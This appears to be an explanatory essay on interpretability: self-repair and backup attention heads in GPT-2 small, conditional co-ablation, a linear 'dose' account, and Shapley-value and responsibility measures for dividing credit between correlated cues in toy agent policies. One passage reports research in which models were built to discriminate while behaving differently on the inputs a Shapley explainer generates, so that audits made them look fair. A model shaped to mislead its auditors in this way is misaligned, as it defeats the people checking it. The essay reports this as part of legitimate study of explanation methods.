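*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) applies both kinds of intervention to a language model that uses names as a shortcut. When the researchers swapped the names in the input, the model followed the shortcut 66.9% of the time. They then ablated each of its 448 attention heads on the swapped inputs. No single head changed this rate by more than 8.8 points, and removing all the heads in the most influential layer only lowered it to 54.7%. No single layer reproduced the effect of blocking a window of four layers, so the researchers conclude that several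 layers read the name. The swap identifies the cue, and the ablations show where the model reads it. However, the redundancy they found is in how the model reads one cue.

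## When one pathway is removed, does a dormant backup take over?

Ablating one component can change what the others do. In the toy policy Backup, the coin pathway keeps the wall pathway switched off. Holding the coin unit A at 0 switches the wall unit B on if B's gate takes A as its input. Similarly, when researchers remove a component from a language model, later components often change their output, and the behaviour partly survives. Researchers call this self-repair and disagree about its cause. On one account, backups switch on when the main components fail. On the other, the later components were already contributing, and the ablation only makes their effect visible.

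### The heads that complete a name

Researchers have studied self-repair most closely in GPT-2 small, on a name-completion task where John gives someone a drink and the model should supply "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the logit margin is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average margin of 3.56 on such sentences, with the model preferring the right name 99.3% of the time.

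Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer three heads, the name movers, away from "John", so the name movers attend to the remaining name and write it to the output. Each head adds its output to a running total that later layers can read, and the final total determines the logits. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's losses when it is wrong.

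When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". Before the knockout, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the others, two copied both names equally, one attended more to "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

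Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so favours networks that can work without any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

They gave the model factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the answer's score. The total effect is how much the score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablation should also disrupt anything that depends on the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

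Their examples showed two kinds of compensation. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the answer's score more than before. Some late layers that normally lowered the answer's score also lowered it less.

### Several causes, or one?

The negative name movers are an example of reduced opposition. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced the signal these heads receive from the name movers with one from a sentence about unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John". They normally attend more to "Mary" because the name movers have already written it, and without that signal they have nothing to suppress.

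Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads across several model families. It was usually partial and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the right word's score rose when they removed a head that had been supporting it.

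One cause of the recovery was rescaling, which involves no backup. The model divides the running total by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division amplifies what is left. On a rough measure, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later heads to compensate for them.

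Another cause was a small number of neurons that cancel part of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

More speculatively, they suggested that an earlier part of the network perhaps produces a signal that a name is needed, and the first capable heads use up that signal, leaving none for the backup name movers. In support of this, when the researchers copied the running total from the point where the name movers read it to the point where the backups read it, the backups began to move names. They also found backups moving names in ordinary text, without any ablation. Some heads with basic jobs, such as continuing repeated text, did not seem to be repaired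 at all.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues applied conditional co-ablation, their method for finding backups, to the name-completion task. The intact model's margin on their sentences was 2.57. The table shows how far the margin fell when they removed the name movers, the backups, or both.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate falls | Fall when removed together |
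|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict. Neither group looks important while the other is present. About half the margin remained without these heads, so other parts of the model also favour "Mary".

The method scores each candidate head u by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the main set S, here the three name movers, is gone:

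score(u) = E(u, with S removed) − E(u, with S present)

E measures how much the ablation changes the logits of all the words in the vocabulary, not just the two names. It is the variance of those changes, with each word weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the predictions, and it gives an E of zero. Because the changes are squared, E measures the size of an effect but not whether it helps the right answer.

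Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component in the intact model can miss a backup completely. In their constructed network, the strength of the answer is q + (1 − q)a, where q is 1 if the main set is present and 0 if not, and a is the backup's activation, which is 1 in the intact model. When q = 1, the strength is 1 whatever a is, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing it has any effect. An irrelevant component with the same activation gives identical measurements. When the main set is removed, the strength equals a, so ablating the backup destroys the answer, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

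For values of 0 and 1, q + (1 − q)a is the same as "q or a". The "dormant" backup in the proof is therefore on, and the network is Parallel. If we instead treat the product (1 − q)a as a separate unit, that unit is 0 in the intact model and the network becomes Backup, with its gate reading the main pathway. The proof applies equally to overdetermination and preemption, and a high score does not distinguish them. The proof covers only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, all in the intact model. Denoising could still distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component, as long as the backup is off in the corrupted run.

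On the real model, the researchers ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups came. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard method that uses only the intact model. Measuring effects after removing the name movers, without subtracting the effects in the intact model, scored 0.758. Still, only four of the top eight heads in the conditional co-ablation ranking were known backups.

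The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any sufficiently damaging ablation. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin, and overall change to the output. When these trios replaced the name movers as the main set, the score fell to about 0.40. Rescaling does not explain the result either, since holding the model's normalization factors at their values from the intact model raised the score to 0.983.

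However, a simple measurement on the intact model came close. Ranking heads by how strongly the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers gave 0.93. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns measurements of one component at a time, but it means researchers can find likely backups here without removing anything. The method's advantage was also smaller on eight other models. The heads it selected did more damage than random heads when removed along with a main set, but a gradient method that used only the intact model did about as well on average (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70).

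### Were the backups already at work?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair has a single cause. In their view, the components that seem to switch on already respond to the signal in a fixed way in the intact model, and removing the signal changes their contribution according to that same response.

Testing for a dormant backup requires more conditions than "pathway present" and "pathway removed". Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation to points on the line between its values on the two statements,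 and called the position on this line the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two values and carries no information about the verdict, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement.

They then measured the contribution E of each later component, meaning how much of the margin for the right verdict disappears when the component takes the value it would have on the paired statement, with the core at the matching dose. A positive E supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their law is a straight line:

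E = own + γλ

"Own" is a component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. One neuron in the model Mistral has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398. It opposes the right verdict by 0.79 at the normal dose, by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and by almost nothing when the core is inverted. Someone who only removed the signal would see the margin recover by 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron had taken over as a backup, although it was only opposing the verdict less.

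Of 81 components downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues then measured the responses at doses of ½ and −½, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines' predictions were typically off by about 9% of a component's range. A slightly curved line fitted these points considerably better, so the response is smooth but only approximately linear.

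The law holds only for λ between −1 and 1, because the responses level off beyond that. The 68 of 81 does not estimate how common such components are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose most promoted or suppressed words included words about truth or falsity. The law may therefore not describe components without such readable labels.

Their account could also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Setting a component to zero or to its average gives a different dose on each pair of prompts. In GPT-2 small, replacing one name mover with its average gave a neutral dose on average, but the dose fell outside the range where the law holds on 40% of pairs. For another name mover, this happened on 8%.

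*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of opposition in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just written, and the amount cancelled grew roughly linearly with the amount written. This pattern developed during training but was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain self-repair in the name-completion task.

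Ahmad and colleagues therefore tested the law on that task. They treated two of the three name movers as the core and swapped the names to make pairs of sentences. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that sit in later layers and can therefore respond, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, γ = −0.89, belonged to head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), one of the negative name movers, and was seven times as steep as the next. The other negative name mover responded along a curve, but its response became nearly linear once the researchers also held head 10.7 fixed, through which it received most of the signal.

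### What separates the two accounts

At least three things can make a component's contribution rise after a signal disappears. The table gives made-up contributions to the margin for three components, called a switch, a spare and a brake.

| Component | Signal intact | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spare | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Brake | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

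Each contribution rises by 0.8 between the first column and the last, so we can't identify the component by comparing only those columns. Holding the component at its original output after removing the signal doesn't help either, since this lowers the margin by 0.8 in every row. The switch differs in the middle column because it does nothing until the signal has fallen far enough.

The spare and the brake both follow a straight line with γ = −0.8, so Ahmad and colleagues would call both of them counterweights, even though the spare always supports the right answer and the brake never does. A counterweight opposes changes in the signal, but it can still support the right answer. Head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues identified as a name mover because it raises the right name's score, is one of the seven counterweights identified by Ahmad and colleagues. One neuron in Mistral even fits the usual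 picture of a dormant backup, with a fitted contribution of 0.002 at the normal dose and 0.095 when the core is neutral.

Ablating the component itself does distinguish the spare from the brake. In the intact model, ablating the spare lowers the margin by 0.2 and ablating the brake raises it by 0.8. Once the signal is gone, ablating the spare lowers the margin by 1.0 and ablating the brake has no effect. If we square these effects, as Gong and colleagues do, the growth score is 0.96 for the spare, 0.64 for the switch and −0.64 for the brake. Their method therefore ranks pure brakes at the bottom, while Ahmad and colleagues find them easily. To this extent, the two papers describe different components.

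Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the eight backups, as a group, act as spares. Ablating them together reduced the margin by 0.30 in the intact model, and by a further 1.02 when the name movers had already been ablated (1.30 for all eleven heads minus 0.28 for the name movers). The backups' direct contribution to the margin was 0.57 in the intact model, so they were never fully dormant, and it rose to 1.68 when the name movers were removed.

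The other 133 heads changed by about as much. Together they lowered the margin by 0.77 in the intact model and raised it by 0.39 after the removal. Gong and colleagues do not break down this group, but it includes the two negative name movers, and a loss of suppression probably explains much of the change. Both accounts therefore seem to describe a substantial part of the repair.

The two papers conflict more directly over whether the backups switch on. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers gradually, scaling down their output by a quarter at a time. The average damage from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These steps are nearly equal, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts. Because the figures are averages over many sentences and eight heads, they could hide switches that flip at different levels in single cases. But "wake up", Gong and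 colleagues' term for what the backups do, is a poor description of the group.

The papers also disagree about at least one head. Gong and colleagues use head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, its slope was too close to zero to detect. They changed the name movers by swapping names instead of setting outputs to zero, and they measured total instead of direct contributions. With another measure of contribution, all ten heads had reliable slopes. Whether a weak backup counts as responding can evidently depend on such choices.

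### Does this amount to preemption?

In preemption, one cause produces the effect and cuts off a second cause that would otherwise have produced it. The switch in the table fits this description, and so does the Backup policy, whose wall unit stays at exactly 0 while the coin pathway is running. A linear response also fits, as long as the line passes through zero when the signal is intact. Suppose the wall unit in Backup were B = P(1 − A), so that the gate opened gradually. With the wall present, B would fall linearly as A rose, and halving A from 1 to ½ would raise B from 0 to ½. The coin pathway would still completely preempt the wall pathway at full strength. The dose account describes how the gate responds, while preemption concerns which pathway produces the effect in a particular run.

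Unlike a backup, a brake cannot produce the answer by itself, so removing the signal it opposes does not bring in another cause. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the head's true contribution after cancellation was only 0.3x. The small effect of ablating the head therefore accurately measures what the head and its brake contribute together.

The backup name movers are partly a case of overdetermination, because they already contribute something alongside the name movers, and partly a case of preemption, because the name movers partly suppress them. Halpern's test, which holds some variables at their actual values, also gives a mixed result. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. A Backup policy would have stopped under this test, but GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" on average because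 other parts of the model supported the answer too.

Of the toy policies, Backup with a gate that reads A seems closest. Removing the name movers' output changes the backups even though the sentence stays the same, so the backups must be responding to the name movers rather than to the words alone. Ahmad and colleagues found that the slopes tracked how closely a later head's weights for choosing where to attend matched what the name movers write, which suggests that the signal reaches the backups through those weights. If a gate read the input directly, ablating the main pathway would leave the backup off, and conditional co-ablation would miss the backup.

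In both papers, several parts of a network contribute to one behaviour. The name movers and their backups all help produce the same name from the same sentence, and the neurons in the true-or-false task all affect the same verdict. Neither paper trains a model on a target and a proxy that always occur together, so neither shows that a network can keep a proxy as a backup for its intended cue.

The same method could look for such a backup in an agent, with one more step. Suppose we ablate the coin pathway in a training level, where the coin and the wall are both to the right, and another pathway keeps the agent going right. That pathway might respond to the wall or, like the first, to the coin. To find out which, we could repeat the ablation in a level with only the coin to the right, where a second coin pathway would still send the agent right and a wall pathway would not.

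## Can Shapley values divide the credit between two cues?

Removing two cues separately and together gives several results for one policy, but researchers often want a single number for how much each cue contributed. They usually use the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. Here the cues replace the people, and the payoff is the agent's tendency to go right.

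The rule avoids the worst failure of the removal test by giving each cue half of the credit, instead of none, in Parallel, where erasing either cue alone changes nothing. But it also gives each cue half in Sum and Joint, which behave quite differently when one cue is missing. The result also depends on what we put in place of an absent cue, and one popular choice gives the wall half even in Single, which ignores the wall.

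### Averaging over every order of joining

Suppose there are n players, and v(S) is the payoff that a group S gets without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The first is the share of joining orders in which the members of S come before i and everyone else comes after. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

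*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. The split depends only on which combinations of parties can pass a law, so having fewer seats doesn't reduce C's share.

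Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the payoff of the whole group minus the payoff of nobody.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, a player's credit is the sum of their credits in each.

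With two cues there are only two orders, so the coin's credit is

φ_T = ½ [v(T) − v(none)] + ½ [v(TP) − v(P)].

A trained policy has no defined output for a missing cue, so we have to define one. The simplest way is to set each absent cue to a baseline value. For example, if the level has both cues to the right and the baseline has neither, v(T) is the value of R when only the coin is present. The last column of the table is the interaction, v(TP) − v(T) − v(P) + v(none), which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects.

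| Policy | v(none) | v(T) | v(P) | v(TP) | Credit (coin, wall) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Parallel, Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |

The coin's ½ averages different contributions in different rows. In Parallel it averages 1, when the coin is added first and sends the agent right, and 0, when the wall has already done so. In Joint it averages 0 when the coin is added first and 1 when it is added second, and in Sum the coin contributes ½ in either order. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy, using the Parallel payoffs for two AI models that always give the same response. Each model gets ½, although either could be removed without loss.

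Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace part of the difficulty to additivity. The axiom suits models that add up their inputs but has no obvious appeal for others. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same credit. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets ½. Joint is also a product, since "T and P" equals T × P.

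### What the interaction adds

Each cue's credit equals its effect alone plus half of the interaction. Reporting the interaction separately preserves information lost in this average. The interaction is −1 for redundant cues, +1 for cues that have an effect only together, and 0 for cues whose effects add. Conditional co-ablation uses the same quantity to find backup heads.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures how each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small interacts with the rest of the network by comparing the head's effect when the rest of the network runs on the clean sentence with its effect when the rest runs on the corrupted one. The interaction is negative for the name movers and for the four backups that most resemble them. Those four backups rank between 4th and 12th of all heads by effect when the rest of the network runs on the corrupted sentence, but between 15th and 128th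 when it runs on the clean one. Other heads, including those that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, have a positive interaction and almost no effect until the right later heads are active, as in Joint.

A single signed number can describe the interaction between two cues but can fail for three or more. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses a model whose output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs tells us nothing about the output, so the only interaction is among all three. Some standard indices are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as spurious values of +¼ or −¼.

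Their alternative gives each input three numbers, based on how much the model's error falls when we add that input to different sets of other inputs. Uniqueness is the smallest of these reductions in error. Redundancy is the reduction from adding the input on its own, minus the smallest reduction. Synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from adding the input on its own. For the toy policies, with squared error and a correct answer of R = 1, each cue in Parallel has a redundancy of 1, each cue in Joint has a synergy of 1, and the coin in Single has a uniqueness of 1. All the other numbers are zero.

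For Sum, the first cue cuts the squared error from 1 to ¼ and the second cuts it from ¼ to 0, so each cue has a uniqueness of ¼ and a redundancy of ½. This redundancy comes entirely from the squaring. If we measure the unsquared error, each cue has a uniqueness of ½ and no redundancy. The interaction therefore depends on the scale of the output, and a researcher should try more than one scale before concluding that two cues overlap.

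### Cues or units as the players

The interaction cannot separate Parallel from Backup while the cues are the players, so we have to use the units A and B instead.

Suppose that each unit in the group keeps the value it had with both cues to the right, and each unit outside the group takes the value it had with neither. In Parallel, both units go from 0 to 1, so each gets ½ and the interaction is −1. In Backup, B is 0 in both cases, so A gets all the credit and the interaction is 0. This method is the Shapley counterpart of freezing B at its actual value in Halpern's test, and it works whichever signal B's gate reads.

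In the game defined by ordinary ablation, the cues stay on the screen, units outside the group are held at 0, and units inside it compute their values as usual. If the gate reads A, holding A at 0 turns B on, so B alone still sends the agent right. Backup then has the same payoffs as Parallel, so each unit gets a Shapley value of ½ and the interaction is −1. A Shapley value calculated from ablations can therefore credit a pathway that was off before the ablation.

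*MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based method for finding redundant components, assumes that a circuit that adds nothing to one active set will add nothing to a larger one. Joint breaks this assumption because the coin adds nothing by itself but adds the full value once the wall is present. The paper warns that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions and networks that reorganise under ablation can violate the assumption.

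### Intervening and conditioning

There are many alternatives to the all-absent baseline. Most Shapley methods for machine learning fill in an absent cue by averaging over examples from the data, in one of two ways. Intervening sets the present cues to their actual values and draws the absent ones from randomly chosen levels, even if that combination never occurs. Conditioning averages only over levels where the present cues have those same values.

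For Single, let q be the share of training levels where both cues are on the right. With no information about the cues, R averages q. If we add the wall by intervening, we put it on the right and take the coin's position from a random level, so R still averages q and the wall adds nothing. If we add the wall by conditioning, we look only at levels where it is on the right. The coin is also on the right in all of them, so R is 1 and the wall adds 1 − q. Conditioning on the coin first also gives 1, so each cue gets (1 − q)/2.

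Conditioning gives the same result for all five policies because it uses only inputs on which they agree. Here are the credits and interactions when half of the training levels have both cues to the right (q = ½).

| Policy | Intervening: coin, wall | Interaction | Conditioning: coin, wall | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | ½, 0 | 0 | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| Parallel, Backup | ¼, ¼ | −½ | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
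| Sum | ¼, ¼ | 0 | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| Joint | ¼, ¼ | +½ | ¼, ¼ | −½ |

The negative interaction in the last column comes from the training levels, where one cue always reveals the other. It is not a sign of redundant pathways, since even Joint has it.

Weaker correlations cause a milder version of the problem. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out a linear model with two inputs whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores the first input and multiplies the second by β, conditioning still gives the first input a credit of ρβx₁/2. With a correlation of 0.9, and with β and both inputs equal to 1, the unused input gets 0.45 and the used one 0.55. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite a real model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditioning gave body mass index a large credit because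 it correlates with inputs the model does use, such as arm circumference.

### Which one is right?

Researchers disagree about whether to intervene or condition when computing Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend intervening in almost all cases, because conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning for risk management, because intervening tests the model on inputs that never occur and can give correlated inputs implausibly large credits. Common software has moved towards intervening, which recent releases of widely used packages do by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

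Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditioning requires a model of how all the inputs relate, and its results change when the analyst lists an extra input that the policy doesn't need. Suppose the analyst also lists a patch of floor that is always on the same side as the coin. Conditioning then splits the credit three ways, so with q = ½ the coin's credit in Single falls from ¼ to 1/6, although neither the network nor the levels have changed.

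Intervening has the opposite weakness, because the network's response to a combination that never occurred in training may only reflect how it extrapolates. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that a popular Shapley method generates, so the method's explanations made the models look fair.

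Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise that intervenes but keeps only realistic combinations of inputs. This helps when correlated inputs sometimes vary separately. The coin and the wall never do, so putting the wall on the right leaves only levels with the coin on the right too, and the compromise gives every policy the same (1 − q)/2 as conditioning does. Any method that uses only the training levels also gives all five policies the same credit, because they agree on all of those levels.

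Intervening is the better way to find out which cue a policy tracks, because the researcher wants to know what the agent will do on unfamiliar inputs where the coin and the wall are separated. Defenders of conditioning often object that behaviour on unrealistic inputs is irrelevant, which is reasonable for a model that will only ever see data like its training data. Here, the worry about extrapolation is instead a reason to build the unfamiliar levels carefully. A real level with the wall on the other side is a better test than an image with the wall blacked out.

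Conditioning is useful for a different purpose, since it can reveal whether a model relies on a protected characteristic, such as gender, through inputs that correlate with it, as Chen, Covert and colleagues note. An auditor may care about this even if the characteristic is not an input. For an agent, the equivalent finding is that the wall's position predicts the action in ordinary levels, which is true of all five policies.

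### Variants that use a causal graph

Other variants use knowledge of how the cues cause one another. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Rozenfeld shows that, for two inputs, ordinary conditioning gives the average of the two possible asymmetric results. Whichever cue must come first, the coin or the wall, gets the whole 1 − q, and the other gets nothing. Because these payoffs come from conditioning, this is true of all five policies, so the order the analyst supplies determines which cue gets the credit.

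Causal Shapley values are computed by intervening on the cues in the world and letting the effects spread to other cues. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) explains the difference with a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking alone, in a population where a gene makes people more likely to smoke. Smoking gets all the credit if we ask why the model predicted cancer, but the gene gets a share if we ask what caused the model to predict cancer.

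For the coin and the wall, the result depends on how the designers generate levels. If a hidden rule places both, moving the wall does not move the coin, and the causal variant gives the same credits as intervening. If the generator instead places the wall and then puts the coin beside it, moving the wall moves the coin, so in Single each cue gets (1 − q)/2. That split is correct for the level generator, but the network still ignores the wall.

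Shapley Flow gives credit to the edges of a causal graph instead of its nodes, which is closer to asking about pathways. If the graph included A and B, the method could in principle credit the edges inside the policy. Chen, Covert and colleagues object that all of these variants need a causal graph, which researchers seldom have. For a trained network, researchers have the full wiring but lack an account of which parts carry which cue.

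A newer proposal, *cc-Shapley* (2026), intervenes on the other features while measuring how informative one feature is. It addresses how the features relate to the quantity to predict, so it provides little evidence about which features a given policy uses.

### Shapley values for agents

Beechey and colleagues apply the rule to policies, treating the features of the agent's current state as players and the probability of an action as the payoff. In their example, a self-driving vehicle reaches a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. Agent A follows the direction and ignores the distance. Agent B turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles". Both choose at random if they lack the information they need. For turning right, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets 0 in Agent A, while each gets 0.25 in Agent B. These are the values for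 Single and Parallel under intervention in the table above.

Beechey and colleagues stipulated how these two agents act on partial information. Their general method fills in missing features by conditioning on the states that the policy visits. They prove that, among policies that see only the known features, the resulting one has the smallest average squared error relative to the original. But if the vehicle only ever saw "10 miles" on signs pointing right, the method would have Agent A turn right on seeing the distance alone, and Agent A would get the same credits as Agent B. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning can credit features that a model never uses, and their framework also allows the intervening version.

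Because the averages run over states that the policy visits, the credits can change when the environment does. In the original training levels, with q = ½, conditioning gives the coin and the wall ¼ each in Single. If the designers then place the two cues independently, the coin's credit rises to ½ and the wall's falls to 0, even though the weights stay the same. A researcher could mistake this for a change in the agent's goal.

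Later work has kept this approach. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) accounts for correlations between features instead of treating them as independent, and *ReShap* (2026) also conditions on visited states. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is to summarise behaviour in a familiar environment. But if the coin and the wall always occurred together, both methods would hide the difference between a policy that tracks the coin and one that tracks the wall.

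Beechey and colleagues also distinguish explaining what an agent does from explaining predictions of how well it will do. The distance on the sign helps an observer predict the length of the journey even if the vehicle ignores it. Similarly, an observer in Single can use the wall to predict where the agent will go, and conditioning gives the wall credit for this predictive value.

Shapley values are also hard to compute for agents that see images. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an exact calculation needs a payoff for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, and describes training a second model to predict the values instead.

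### Ties that come from retraining

An equal split can also come from averaging over networks that are not redundant. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (ranking every pair). Two equally good models can differ in which of two inputs they rely on more, so a faithful ranking has to change when one model replaces the other. In 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, the ranking was unstable under retraining with a new random seed. The order of interchangeable inputs can flip half of the time. Conditioning doesn't solve this when the inputs have equal causal effects.

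Their remedy is to average the Shapley values over many retrained models and report a tie between interchangeable inputs. Suppose half the seeds produce Single and the other half produce its mirror image, a policy that follows only the wall. With the all-absent baseline, the credits are (1, 0) in the first half and (0, 1) in the second, so the average is (½, ½). Every copy of Parallel also gets (½, ½). The average accurately describes the training procedure, but we can't use it to determine which cue a particular agent will follow. In the yellow-line experiment, where some agents preferred red and others green, an average over agents would have hidden most of what the researchers found.

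### Degree of responsibility

Philosophers' work on actual causes led to another way of grading causes, by degree of responsibility. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define this degree as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the effect depends on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

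In Parallel, the coin becomes decisive only after we remove the wall, so k = 1 and each cue has a degree of ½. In Joint, each cue is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. The measure therefore distinguishes these two policies with one number per cue, which Shapley values cannot do. This is possible because the measure doesn't satisfy efficiency, as the degrees add up to 1 in Parallel and 2 in Joint.

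The sum of the two cues' degrees depends on how we describe the effect. If the effect is R = 1, erasing either cue prevents it, so each has a degree of 1 and the sum is 2. If the effect is R > 0, each has a degree of ½ and the sum is 1.

The result for backup depends on which variables the model includes, as it did for actual causes. With only T, P and R, each cue has a degree of ½. If we add A and B, the coin's degree is 1, because the effect depends on the coin once we hold B at its actual value of 0, and the wall's degree is 0. Chockler and Halpern point out that we might exclude this case, because a level with a wall and no coin would normally switch B on. The coin's degree is then ½ again, and the wall's is still 0.

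The measure also misses some differences in responsibility, because it depends only on the smallest change needed. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players in which the responsible groups are players 1 and 3, or players 2 and 3. Under its version of the measure, all three have a degree of ½, although player 3 belongs to both groups. The Shapley formula, applied to a game that either group can win, gives player 3 a credit of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern likewise concede that a voter in a 1–0 win and a voter in a 100–99 win both have a degree of 1. They mention work on a Shapley-based definition to separate such cases. More recent work, such as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), defines degrees of responsibility as Shapley values.

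Kumar and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure as the three-player game. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. They argue, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, that people explain the long wings by the temperature, which was necessary, rather than by a mutation that had a substitute. The Shapley values also rank the temperature first, again with 2/3 of the credit against 1/6 for each mutation. But a reader who saw only the 1/6 would not learn that either mutation was enough once the temperature was right. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that the exact value of a responsibility measure may have no meaning beyond ranking causes, and an equal split does not even rank them.

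### An equal split when the cues conflict

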